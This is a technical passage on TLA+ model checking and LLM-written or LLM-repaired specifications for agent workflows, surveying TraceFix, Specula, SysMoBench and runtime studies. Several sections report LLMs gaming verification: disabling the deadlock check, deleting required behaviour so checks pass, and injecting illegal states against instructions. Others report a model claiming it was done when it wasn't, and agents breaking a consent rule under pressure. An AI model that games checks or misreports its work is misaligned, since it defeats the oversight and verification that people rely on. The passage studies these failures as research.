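If a limit silently cuts off part of the search, a safety check misses any errors beyond the limit. A liveness check can miss every violation, because its counterexamples are infinite runs and the limit may cut all of them off.

`Termination` fails in the repaired survey workflow because revisions can cycle forever. Adding a counter, `rounds`, removes the cycle because each revision now leads to a new state. With the constraint `rounds < 3`, TLC stops exploring each run at the third revision. The only complete runs left are those in which the reviewer accepts a draft, so TLC reports that `Termination` holds, even though the reviewer can still refuse every draft.

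*The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)* (2023) describes a more extreme case. Each node in its specification had a generation number, and a constraint stopped the search when the number reached 3 on one node. Every run eventually reached that limit, so TLC did not check the liveness property on any run. The TLA+ Toolbox did warn about the constraint.

A limit inside the specification, by contrast, tends to produce false alarms. *Agent Control Protocol*, first published in March 2026, documents a case in detail. The protocol screens agents' requests and should eventually refuse an agent that floods it with them. The model records each decision in a ledger of limited length and stops evaluating requests once the ledger is full. With one agent, seven ledger entries and a flood threshold of four requests, TLC confirmed eleven invariants and four temporal properties in about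 47 minutes.

With two agents sharing a six-entry ledger, all the invariants held, but after four hours TLC reported that a temporal property had failed. It ran out of memory before it could print the counterexample. According to Fernandez, the two agents together fill the ledger before the flood rule can take effect. The model then stops evaluating requests, which the real protocol would not do, so the refusal never occurs. Fernandez calls this a "resource-induced liveness obstruction". The diagnosis is plausible, but there is no trace to confirm it.

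Fernandez then raised the limit to eleven entries. In 10.5 hours, TLC found 4.29 billion distinct states and no invariant violations, then stopped because 584 GB of data had filled the disk. The paper presents this as verification of safety at the correct limit, but TLC had not finished the search. Whether liveness holds with two agents remains open because the model is too large to check for it.

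A longer ledger may not solve the problem anyway, because refusals also take up ledger entries in the printed model. One agent could use up the spare room and leave the other without its refusal. A separate limit for each agent, which Fernandez mentions as future work, would prevent that. The ledger limit also weakens safety checking. A full ledger can leave the model without a next step, and Fernandez ran the one-agent check with the `-deadlock` flag, which switches off the deadlock check.

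Liveness checks need more time and memory than invariant checks. *Using Temporal Properties* explains that TLC only has to see each state once to check an invariant, but must also consider the connections between states to check liveness. According to *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC*, TLC combines the state graph with a second graph derived from the property, then searches the combined graph for cycles. When TLC ran out of memory on the two-agent model, it was working through 165 million entries for 27.6 million states.

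Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in the names of identical agents. With seven such agents, it can shrink the search by a factor of up to 5,040, the number of ways to order seven names. The reduction is safe for checking an invariant if neither the specification nor the invariant singles out an agent. In the dining philosophers problem, for example, philosophers who pick up numbered forks in a fixed order are not interchangeable.

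Symmetry reduction can hide a liveness fault. When the coder and the tester share one server, it merges the state in which the coder has the server with the state in which the tester has it. TLC then can't distinguish a run in which the coder takes the server every time from a run in which the two take turns, and that is the distinction `NoStarvation` depends on.

*Symmetry and Liveness* (Lamport, 2015) explains that when TLC checks liveness with symmetry reduction, it may fail to report a violation even if the specification and the property are both symmetric. When it does report one, the trace may be wrong and may even contain steps that the specification forbids.

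### Ways past the bounds

If a model is too large to search completely, TLC can check random runs instead. A post on the TLA+ mailing list, *TLC simulation mode*, cites an experiment by the model-checking researcher Igor Konnov in which long random runs did not find bugs reliably. Random runs are useful for a quick look at a specification, but they can't replace the full search.

Apalache, a second model checker for TLA+, translates the specification into logical constraints for a solver instead of listing states one by one. The solver can treat a variable such as `rounds` as an arbitrary number. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) reports that processor designers find it laughable to check their models any other way. It adds that state-by-state search is still used because any engineer can understand it, estimate the number of states and adjust the model.

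Apalache has bounds of its own. It searches runs up to a chosen length, and *TLA+ model checking made symbolic* (2019), which introduced it, says that the specification's parameters, such as the number of agents, must be fixed as they are for TLC. It can get past the limit on length if the user supplies an *inductive invariant*, a condition `Inv` that passes two tests:

```
Init => Inv
Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
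```

The condition holds at the start, and any step from a state that satisfies it leads to a state that also satisfies it. It therefore holds throughout runs of any length, even though the solver checked only one step.

Finding such a condition is the hard part. "The coder and the tester never use the server at the same time" is true but not inductive. Consider a state in which the coder is using the server while `holder` is "nobody". No run gets there, but the second test includes it, and from there the tester could take the server too. A more informative condition excludes that state:

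```
Inv == \A a \in Agents : (pc[a] = "use") => (holder = a)
```

This passes both tests and implies that two agents never use the server at the same time. The argument doesn't depend on the number of agents, so TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, can establish this result for teams of any size.

Proofs used to take experts a long time, and AI agents now write many of them. In *TLAPS-Bench*, agents test a candidate invariant with TLC or Apalache on a small model, use any counterexample to correct it, and then write the proof for TLAPS to check. One of the specifications they handled describes the queue in which TLC stores unexplored states on disk. It is 1,567 lines long, and nobody had proved its target property before.

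TLAPS has limited support for liveness, which is one reason for *TLA-Verus*, published in October 2026. It translates TLA+ specifications into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and LLM agents write the proofs. A conventional translator produced 5,160 usable tasks from 16,459 specification-property pairs, and the agents proved 3,094 of them. When an LLM translated the specifications instead, the agents proved 492 of 500 sampled tasks, but all 500 came from properties they had already proved using the conventional translation.

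Liveness tasks were again the hardest. Eleven language models each attempted ten tasks of each kind, and they succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 for each other kind. The two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, solved every task.

A proof in Verus covers runs of any length, but it applies to the translation, which isn't guaranteed to match the original. For the 2,066 tasks without a proof, the method doesn't reliably show whether the property is false or merely hard to prove. *TLA-Verus* also warns that some properties hold only under assumptions hidden in TLC's configuration file, such as a state constraint. Without that constraint, a property that passed in TLC may be false.

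### Errors in the checker

TLC identifies states by their 64-bit fingerprints. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC treats the later one as already visited and never explores it. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the expected number of collisions among n states is about n²/2^65. For the 7.7 million states of task 3H, that is less than one in 600,000. For the 4.29 billion states of the two-agent protocol, it is about one half, giving a 39% chance of at least one collision.

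Programming errors in the tools are harder to estimate. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) presents FuzzTLA, which generates random TLA+ specifications, runs both TLC and Apalache on them and compares the verdicts. Across about 20 million specifications, it found 110 problems, including 22 incorrect verdicts: 17 from Apalache, four from TLC and one from a new checker, Manyan.

In one case, Apalache wrongly treated a set of functions as empty, which removed some of the initial states, so it missed errors reachable from them. Both tools also mishandled some temporal formulas. Konnov remarks that nobody would write those formulas by hand, but an automatic translation could produce them. They therefore matter more for specifications that a program or an LLM generates.

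In 2026, people also began to generate model checkers with AI. Konnov lists four new alternatives to TLC: Everystate, Manyan, TLX and Perera's Warpspec. FuzzTLA found 21 problems in Manyan in only a few test campaigns, and 26 in TLC in more than 90. Because Manyan was tested much less, its single incorrect verdict doesn't show that it is more reliable than TLC. Perera's practice of comparing state counts with TLC is a sensible precaution, but it can't reveal a mistake that both checkers share.

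How much such bugs matter in practice is debatable. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that verification tools should be treated as critical software, since a defect in one can undermine its guarantees. Its author has helped find bugs in several verifiers but is not fully convinced that they pose a real danger. Four wrong verdicts in millions of deliberately strange specifications are a small worry for a workflow built from a few agents, queues and locks, where a badly chosen constraint is more likely to cause a false pass.

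The team can expose either problem by reintroducing a known error, such as the analyst that stops after one request, and repeating the check with the same limits and options. TLC should find the deadlock after the first revision request. With the constraint `rounds < 1`, it does not, because the search ends just before the writer reads that request.

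## Specifications written and repaired by LLMs

In TraceFix, an LLM writes the specification and also corrects it whenever TLC finds an error. The work goes round a loop:

1. The LLM reads a description of the task in ordinary language and writes the topology, then each agent's steps in PlusCal.
2. TLC searches the translated specification for errors.
3. If TLC finds one, the LLM receives the counterexample along with the topology and the PlusCal source, edits the steps and returns to step 2.
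4. The loop ends when TLC has searched every state within the bounds and found nothing wrong.

The loop works because a program can easily check a concurrent protocol, even though writing a correct one is hard. Xia and colleagues treat the LLM's first draft as provisional and use TLC to search it for errors.

Suppose the LLM has written the survey workflow with an analyst that stops after serving one request. A report that the check failed doesn't show whether the cause is a missing message, a misplaced label or an agent that stops too early, so a fresh draft may contain the same mistake. The counterexample ends with the writer at `getFigures`, the analyst at `Done` and an unread "request" in the queue, which narrows the repair to two agents. It also gives the LLM a specific way to test the repair, since the new version must be able to continue from the point where the old one got stuck.

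In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which LLM agents write TLA+ specifications of existing software. When a recorded run of the software doesn't fit the specification, TLC reports only how far into the run it got. The mistake may lie many steps earlier, so they built a debugger that lets the LLM stop at any step and inspect the variables.

It is still unclear how much a counterexample helps, because Xia and colleagues report no comparison in which the LLM had to make repairs without the trace, knowing only that there was a deadlock.

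### The 48 tasks

The TraceFix benchmark has sixteen scenarios, from writing software to running a semiconductor plant, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The descriptions name the participants, the shared resources, the channels and the tools, but give no lock order and no handshakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to work those out:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Verified at the first attempt | Repair attempts |
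|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Medium | 16 | 12 (75%) | 6 |
| Hard | 16 | 4 (25%) | 21 |
| All | 48 | 30 (62.5%) | 29 |

The other eighteen tasks passed within four repairs, and eleven needed only one. The task that needed four was a parallel software build with seven agents.

Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with searches that ran out of time, three with PlusCal syntax errors and one with a channel that still held a message at the end. Six of the deadlocks arose because a central agent stopped, as the analyst does, while other agents could still need it. Seven more came from separate labels inside an `either`, a mistake that may exist only in the PlusCal. These seven, the five timeouts and the three syntax errors make 15 repairs that may have corrected the notation or the size of the search rather than a fault that would have occurred when the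 agents ran.

All nine tasks with locks but no channels passed on the first attempt, because the LLM had every agent take its locks in alphabetical order. Xia and colleagues conclude that every failure came from message channels combined with retries, branches or handshakes. Task 6H is an exception, because two agents in its unrepaired version take two locks in opposite orders. The LLM seems to order locks less reliably when the agents also exchange messages.

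On average, a task took just under ten minutes and cost $4.33. TLC ran for less than a minute of that, so the LLM's work took most of the time. A team pays the $4.33 once per workflow, which is about the price of 23 runs of the finished workflow with GPT-5 mini.

A final pass rate of 100% shows that the repair loop converges. It is weak evidence that the specifications are right, because the LLM makes whatever edits are needed to get TLC to report no error.

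### Repairs that remove the problem

The shortest repair of the survey workflow leaves the analyst alone and deletes the reviewer's request for a revision:

```
review:
    receive(drafts, "draft");
    send(verdicts, "accept");
```

TLC now finds seven states and no deadlock, and every queue is empty at the end. All of TraceFix's properties hold. The analyst still stops after one request, but it never receives a second, because the workflow no longer includes the revisions the task required.

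A simple way to catch this is to claim that the behaviour never happens and expect TLC to disagree:

```
NeverRevised == verdicts /= <<"revise">>
```

This invariant fails after five steps in a faithful specification, so if it holds, the specification has lost the revisions. A TLA+ property can't require something to be possible, but this check tests for possibility indirectly, and it is easy enough to repeat for every behaviour the task needs, such as each retry and each refusal.

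Timeouts make such deletions more likely, since a search that runs out of time produces no counterexample. The only feedback the LLM gets is that the model is too big, and the obvious fix is to shrink it. All five timeouts in TraceFix occurred on hard tasks with retry loops and open choices. Lower queue limits or simpler retries resolved them, but the simulated environment where the agents later ran kept the original retries, so the agents could reach situations that TLC had not checked.

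Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift, and say that the guarantee then covers the repaired model but less of the original task. When they later ran agents on verified and unverified protocols, verification had no benefit on one of the tasks that had timed out and only a moderate benefit on another. It had a clear benefit on the tasks with deadlocks.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*. They had eight open-weight LLMs translate 400 short Python functions into TLA+ and use TLC's error messages to correct their mistakes. With two worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 produced a model that passed TLC for 66% of the functions within three attempts. But on average, its passing models contained only half the states in a reference model that people had checked by hand.

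Chen and colleagues then used an ordinary program to rewrite each function as an explicit state machine before giving it to the LLM. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate fell to 56%, but its overlap with the reference rose to 69%. One reason they suggest is that the LLM had fewer chances to get past TLC by restructuring the program. If so, some of the lost passes were for specifications that didn't follow the original program's structure.

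### Checks that cannot fail

A specification can also pass because its properties rule nothing out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. An LLM had to formalise the deliberately wrong step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45), and it declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement becomes provable.

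One extra letter does the same to the survey workflow:

```
askFigures:
    send(requests, "requests");
```

The analyst waits for "request", so the workflow stops after one step. TLC normally reports this as a deadlock. With the deadlock check off, it finds two states and prints "No error has been found". `Drained` holds because the agents never finish. A tutorial by Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, has a similar example in which a typo keeps three computers from ever electing a leader, but the safety check still passes.

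The deadlock check is easy to lose. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the configuration file for every TLC run contains this line:

```
CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE
```

That is defensible there because each specification describes a single Python function, and TLC would otherwise report a deadlock when the function returns. The same line in an agent workflow's configuration disables the most important check. An LLM that can edit the file can make a deadlocked workflow pass by adding only that line.

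It's therefore safer to prevent the LLM from editing the properties and the configuration during repairs. TraceFix partly does this, since it derives its properties from the topology and has the LLM edit only the agents' steps. But lowering the queue limit after a timeout also changes what is checked. `NeverRevised` also gives some protection, because in the workflow with the misspelt request it holds when it should fail.

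Instructions alone do not stop every LLM from cheating. Specula requires its agents to reproduce each suspected bug in the real software and forbids them to force the software into an illegal state to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 injected an illegal state anyway for six of the 39 false bugs that reached this stage, while Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, never did.

Specula's better protection is to require that the specification both allow everything the software did in recorded runs and satisfy the invariants. The LLM therefore can't satisfy the invariants just by deleting behaviour, or match the recorded runs just by allowing everything.

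A repair to the specification of Kudu, a database storage system, shows why both are necessary. To make the specification match a recorded run, the LLM let a server overwrite the end of its log with whatever a message contained. The specification then matched the run, but TLC found that a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. The correct rule is to overwrite only where the entries conflict.

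TraceFix has only half of this protection. It checks properties that rule out specifications that allow too much, but it has no way to reject one that allows too little. The LLM writes the specification before there is a running workflow to compare it with, and the only other record of what the workflow should do is the task description, which TLC can't read.

### Writing a specification or remembering one

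Other researchers built SysMoBench, a benchmark that tests how well LLMs write TLA+ specifications of existing systems. They asked Claude to specify how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps the logs of several servers identical. In a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the computing society ACM, they report that the result parsed and ran in TLC but was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about etcd in it.

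SysMoBench tries to tell the two apart. It gives an LLM the source code of one of eleven systems and checks the specification in four phases:

- **Syntax:** the specification parses.
- **Runtime:** TLC can execute it without an error.
- **Conformance:** its steps match those in recordings of the real system.
- **Invariants:** it satisfies the system's main safety and liveness properties.

Most of the eleven LLMs in the May 2026 results scored close to 100% on syntax. Runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%. The leading models averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, although Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on invariants.

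Claude Sonnet, for example, made two mistakes in its specification of ZooKeeper, a coordination service for servers. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote for a leader, the new vote replaces the old one. The specification kept both, as textbook models of voting often do, so outdated votes could still count. It also ignored any message from a later election round, whereas the real code moves on to that round and then handles the message. The specification therefore allowed states that ZooKeeper can't reach and excluded states that it enters in every election.

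An LLM could make the same kind of mistake with an agent workflow, because its training data doesn't include a company's own rules, such as one that lets a late verdict from the legal reviewer override an earlier one from the editor. The data does include many examples of the dining philosophers problem and Raft, which may be why TraceFix's lock-only tasks went so well.

According to a summary on daily.dev, a review of the original SysMoBench paper objects that the benchmark's systems are mostly consensus protocols like Raft, and that its conformance score may penalise a specification for sensibly leaving out detail. The second objection matters for agent workflows, where most of the modelling work consists of leaving out detail.

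LLMs do much better when they can work in a loop. In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues, some of whom also built SysMoBench, applied its four measures to five further systems, with invariants that they wrote by hand:

| Setup | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
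| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

Access to the parser and TLC made hardly any difference by itself. A procedure that forces the LLM to check its specification against the software and correct it did help, but it failed with the weakest model, partly because that model often reported that it was finished when it wasn't.

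Across 48 systems, including MongoDB and parts of the GCC compiler, Specula's loop had to repair the model every time and revise the invariants for 36 systems. About 91% of these errors took one round to fix and none took more than four, much as in TraceFix. Specula found 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking and the rest while its agents were reading and modelling the code. Of the 249, 207 were new, and developers have confirmed 68 so far. A system typically took under four hours and cost $57.

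Of the violations that Specula tried to reproduce in the real software, 47.5% were bugs and 48.8% were false alarms caused by mistakes in the model or the invariants. For example, the LLM wrote an invariant for SONiC, a network operating system, that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. TLC refuted it four times, each time with a legitimate situation, before the LLM found the right rule.

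TraceFix could have the same problem, because it treats every counterexample as a fault in the agents' steps. Its standard properties are much harder to get wrong than the gateway rule. But if a team adds a mistaken rule of its own, the LLM will change a sound workflow to satisfy it, and there is no running software to show that the workflow was right.

### The lowest scores

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They took 26 published specifications and asked 30 LLMs to write them from the accompanying comments or, in some runs, to complete a partial text. The 25 open-weight models tried each specification with four kinds of prompt. At best, 26.6% of their attempts parsed and 8.6% passed TLC. GPT-5 did best of the five proprietary models: 26 of its specifications parsed and seven (26.9%) passed.

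These figures are weak evidence of what a current system can do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had one attempt, without the TLC feedback that made the difference in TraceFix and Specula. With three of the four kinds of prompt, no attempt passed TLC, and the study attributes at least 97% of those failures to the test environment, such as TLC not finding a module. With the fourth kind, most TLC failures came from invalid configuration files.

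Bisharat and colleagues also count a specification as semantically correct if it passes TLC. A specification that stops after one step can pass, so even the 8.6% may be too high.

### Liveness properties

In the original 2025 SysMoBench paper, the LLMs' specifications violated 41.9% of the liveness properties and 8.3% of the safety properties, according to the summary on daily.dev. The May 2026 scores combine the two kinds of property, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

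Specula mostly avoids the problem. Only 0.9% of the properties it generated are liveness properties, and it checks temporal formulas only for the few models that TLC can search completely. For the other models, it relies on the deadlock check and on invariants that exclude known causes of waiting.

Specifications written by LLMs can work well for finding bugs. Specula found a fault dating from 2021 in libgomp, GCC's library for parallel programs, where threads wait for one another at a barrier. One way of waking a thread failed to record that work was pending, so the thread could go back to sleep with a task still in the queue, and then no thread could continue. The rule that exposed the fault was that a task which wakes a thread must also set the "pending" flag.

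Cheng and colleagues label this a liveness invariant, but a finite run can violate it, so it is a safety property. `NoDeadLetters` is the equivalent rule for the survey workflow. Neither rule would detect a reviewer and a writer exchanging drafts forever.

An LLM repairing a failed liveness check can also make it pass by strengthening the fairness assumptions, without improving the workflow. In the repaired survey workflow, adding `SF_vars(Accept)` makes `Termination` pass without changing any agent's steps. This is reasonable if someone has decided to assume that the reviewer eventually accepts, but an LLM that adds the line has made that decision for them. A reader who compares only the agents' steps before and after the repair will miss the new assumption.

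### Sixteen fixes for the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, brought TLA+ to a much wider audience with a post about modeling software with an LLM. He had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to model the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, using Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and in some places TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced sixteen proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which things happen. Mészáros and colleagues put the post's views at about a million.

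Some readers concluded that anyone can now verify software with a prompt, and others that nobody knows what such proofs are about. Tolmach and Klaus, replying for the formal verification company Runtime Verification, think the second group is half right. They accept that the bugs are real and call the method an excellent way to find more, but argue that a run like this doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

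Their argument rests on two gaps that no proof checker can close. The model is the LLM's reading of the code, and it may omit an error path or assume that a function never calls itself before it finishes. The property may also not express what anyone wanted. If an LLM writes the model, the property and the proof, both gaps can go unnoticed unless someone reads the model and the property.

Having a second LLM read the specification only partly solves the problem. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, LLM judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications for Rust programs. Neither study used TLA+, but there is no obvious reason why TLA+ specifications should be easier to judge.

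None of this counts against the sixteen fixes, because a race condition that someone can point to in the code is a fault even if the specification that led to it was poor. Specula can report no false bugs, even though half of its counterexamples are false alarms, because it counts a violation as a bug only after reproducing it in the software and leaves the few unresolved cases for its users to judge. There is no similar way to confirm a pass, which depends on every line of the specification and every setting of the check.

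Wayne, who teaches TLA+, made a more basic point in reply to the same post, which is that someone has to supply a property before TLC can check it. Many requirements, such as that the survey article should be good, have no formula. Others, such as a limit on the response time of 95% of requests, are precise but don't fit TLA+. Wayne had already written in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and that beginners who write specifications with AI get poor results. He thinks experts gain a great deal from the same tools.

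Two months later, Wayne co-authored an example with experts in charge, Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026). It describes how Claude Fable 5.2 derived TLA+ models from two widely used Raft libraries, etcd's and HashiCorp's. The authors chose which features to model and which scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties themselves. They then alternated between model checking, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The final proofs cover Raft's main safety properties for the modeled features, with the fixes applied.

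For an agent workflow, that kind of review is much less work than writing the specification. The reader can skip most of the PlusCal and focus on the topology, the branches of each `either`, the properties, the fairness assumptions and the configuration file. A reader would easily notice the missing "revise" branch in the survey workflow. In a seven-agent workflow after four rounds of repairs, it helps to compare the final version with the first draft and check why each missing branch was removed.

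## From a verified model to running agents

TLC checks a specification, but the agents that later do the work are LLMs with prompts and tools. To conclude from a passing check that those agents won't deadlock, an engineer needs three premises:

1. **No deadlock in the specification.** In every reachable state, either `Next` allows a step or all the agents have finished.
2. **Conformance.** Every run of the real system is a behaviour that the specification allows.
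3. **Progress.** As long as the specification allows a step that changes something, some agent in the real system eventually takes one.

Together, the premises imply that the real system never gets stuck before its agents have finished. Conformance means the system is always in a state the specification can reach. The first premise ensures that a next step is possible from that state, and progress ensures that some agent takes a step. TLC establishes only the first premise.

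A system can conform to `[][Next]_vars` without making progress, because the formula also allows it to stand still. In the repaired survey workflow, the reviewer's LLM might read the draft, write down its opinion and end its turn without sending a verdict. The specification treats reading a draft and sending a verdict as one step, so that step hasn't happened yet. The system stays in a state that TLC has examined, although two next steps are possible.

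Agents that don't conform to the checked specification can reach a deadlock that the specification rules out. In the repaired specification, the coder and the tester both take the repository before the server. At run time, the coder's LLM might reserve the server first because machines are scarce that day. If the tester has already taken the repository, the two agents are back in their circular wait.

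A liveness result requires a stronger form of progress than ruling out deadlock does. For deadlock, it is enough that some agent keeps moving, written `WF_vars(Next)` in TLA+, and a heartbeat alone would satisfy that. `Revised`, the property that every request for a revision leads to a new draft, relies on weak fairness for each agent, so at run time each agent must eventually take any step that stays enabled. If the check also assumed strong fairness for a lock, the real lock service has to give every waiting agent a turn. For example, if three agents share an API account with a rate limit and the retry code always serves the same two first, the third starves even though some agent is always moving.

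### What a prompt can secure

Agents usually receive their workflow as text. TraceFix copies each agent's verified PlusCal code word for word into its system prompt, along with the channels and locks it may use. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a prompt can never guarantee compliance, because an LLM samples every decision about what to do next. A capable LLM will follow a three-step recipe most of the time. In longer workflows, it may no longer follow some rules by the fifth step, and beyond some point each added rule takes attention away from the others.

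*COVENANT* (2026) reports that agents following written procedures can skip required steps, take branches the procedure doesn't support, or end the workflow too early. Skipped steps and unsupported branches violate conformance, and stopping early violates progress.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, measured how well agents for a simulated airline follow a single ordering rule, which requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule in all 50 tasks. When each simulated customer pushed back once, telling the agent to get on with it, it changed bookings without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

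A team that had tested only with cooperative customers would have seen no violations. The benchmark score would not have revealed the problem either. In the first run with difficult customers, Haiku broke the rule in 13 tasks but still got full marks on eight of them because the final bookings were correct.

The longer a run, the more likely an agent is to depart from the protocol at least once. One of the TraceFix setups averages 62 tool calls per run. If an agent departs from the protocol once in a thousand calls, about 6% of runs of that length contain a departure. Most departures are harmless, but a single one at the wrong point can cause a deadlock.

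Better LLMs reduce the problem. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested agents on multi-step plans while users cancelled some steps and had others redone. Two open-weight agents that kept track of the plan as text failed at every plan size. Reasoning at each turn fixed this only for a frontier agent. When code enforced the plan, the choice of LLM hardly affected the results.

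### TraceFix's agents at run time

Xia and colleagues tested what happens when LLM agents carry out the TraceFix protocols. Each of the 48 tasks has a simulated environment with its own tools and a list of objectives. The researchers ran every task in four setups, with either GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano as the agents, and with zero, one or two injected faults. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. An injected fault is a failed tool call that the agent has to retry, such as a build that times out.

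- **Topology monitor.** The agents have the verified protocol in their prompts and use tools to send, receive, acquire and release. A monitor rejects any operation that names an undeclared channel, lock or label.
- **Prompts only.** The agents have the same tools and protocol-derived prompts, but the monitor checks only that the tool exists.
- **Mediator.** A program handles all lock and channel operations on the agents' behalf, so they can't violate the protocol.
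- **Chat only.** The agents talk in a shared chat room and have no locks, channels or coordination tools.

With GPT-5 mini, each setup had 432 runs:

| Setup | Objectives met, on average | Runs that met all objectives | Deadlock or livelock | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 93 s |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 136 s |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 125 s |
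| Chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 229 s |

The monitor's log is direct evidence that putting a protocol in an agent's prompt doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In its 432 runs with GPT-5 mini, the monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run or one for every twenty tool calls. Each time, an agent that had the protocol in its prompt had tried to use something outside the declared topology. With GPT-5 nano, the monitor rejected 2,350 operations.

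The monitor does not check the order of steps. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to agents that took steps in the wrong order, and suggest that tracking each agent's position could close the gap. The mediator's results make it doubtful that this would remove every failure. Under the mediator, agents could not violate the protocol, and all the protocols had passed TLC, yet 4.5% of runs still ended in deadlock or livelock. Xia and colleagues don't break this figure down by cause. An LLM may have stopped responding, or agents may have looped, which TLC had not been set to check for. The simulation also kept retries that some of the repaired specifications had left out.

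With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two setups. Prompts alone did worse than the mediator with this model. Xia and colleagues describe the verified protocol as a buffer against weaker LLMs, but the prompt-only agents had instructions from the same protocol and their score fell twice as much, so enforcement is the more likely explanation.

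For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether verification helps. The drop from 21.1% to 8.8% measures the effect of the monitor, because the agents in both setups received the protocol. The chat-only agents had no protocol, locks, channels or coordination tools, and the lack of any of these could explain their 32.6%. More than 60% of their tool calls involved a resource that another agent was using.

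### What verification adds

To isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran a paired experiment on 15 tasks. For each task, they compared a protocol that had failed TLC with the version that passed, using the topology monitor both times. Over 270 runs, the rate of deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% with the failed protocols to 14.1% with the verified ones, and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest without injected faults, as one would expect if most of the design errors are in retries and revisions.

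That is good evidence that repair helps, although with only 15 tasks, a handful could account for much of the effect. It is weaker evidence that repair helps by removing deadlocks, because the repaired prompts can also be more explicit. In task 6H, for example, they specify which retry path the agents should follow after a failure, which might improve the results even if the original protocol could not deadlock.

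The benefit of verification is also smaller across the whole benchmark, because 30 of the 48 protocols passed TLC at the first attempt and checking them did not change how their agents ran. Averaged over all 48 tasks, the 17-point reduction on 15 tasks is about five points, whereas the monitor reduced deadlock and livelock by 12. Verification should matter more for difficult workflows, since 12 of the 16 hard tasks had a faulty first draft.

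Task 6H is the one for which Xia and colleagues report separate results. Its unrepaired protocol contained a circular wait and a reviewer that stopped too early:

| Protocol for 6H | No faults | One fault | Two faults | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed TLC | 100% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 0 of 9 runs |
| Passed TLC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 9 runs |

The percentages are the average share of objectives met. TLC had proved that the first protocol can deadlock, but none of its nine runs did. The flaw showed up only as unfinished work after a tool had failed. The runs may have avoided deadlock because an agent whose review request goes unanswered gives up and ends its turn, whereas a PlusCal process would wait forever. A team that counted only deadlocks would have judged the two protocols equally good.

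### Dining philosophers with a rule in the prompt

A short rule in a prompt can work very well. In *DPBench*, their dining philosophers benchmark, Hasan and BusiReddyGari also changed only the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM with the highest deadlock rate:

| Prompt | Episodes with deadlock |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game, no goal | 20 of 20 |
| Default: rules and the goal of avoiding deadlock | 27 of 30 |
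| Predict what your neighbours will do | 1 of 20 |
| Sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0 of 20 |
| Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0 of 20 |

The last prompt gives a safe order for grabbing forks, which prevents the circular wait because the philosophers can never all hold their left fork or all hold their right one. Gemini's agents seem to have followed it exactly, since all twenty episodes produced the same number of meals. They ate 0.733 meals per time step, compared with 0.275 for the agents told to wait sometimes.

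Twenty clean episodes are compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The rule is also much easier to follow than a TraceFix protocol, because it fits in a few lines and each decision is a choice among four actions. Most agent workflows have more steps and more ways to go wrong.

*DPBench* counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two. In that state, agents can still release their forks or wait, so a specification of the game would have no deadlock in TLC's sense. *DPBench* also counts an episode as a deadlock if it reaches 30 time steps before everyone has eaten enough.

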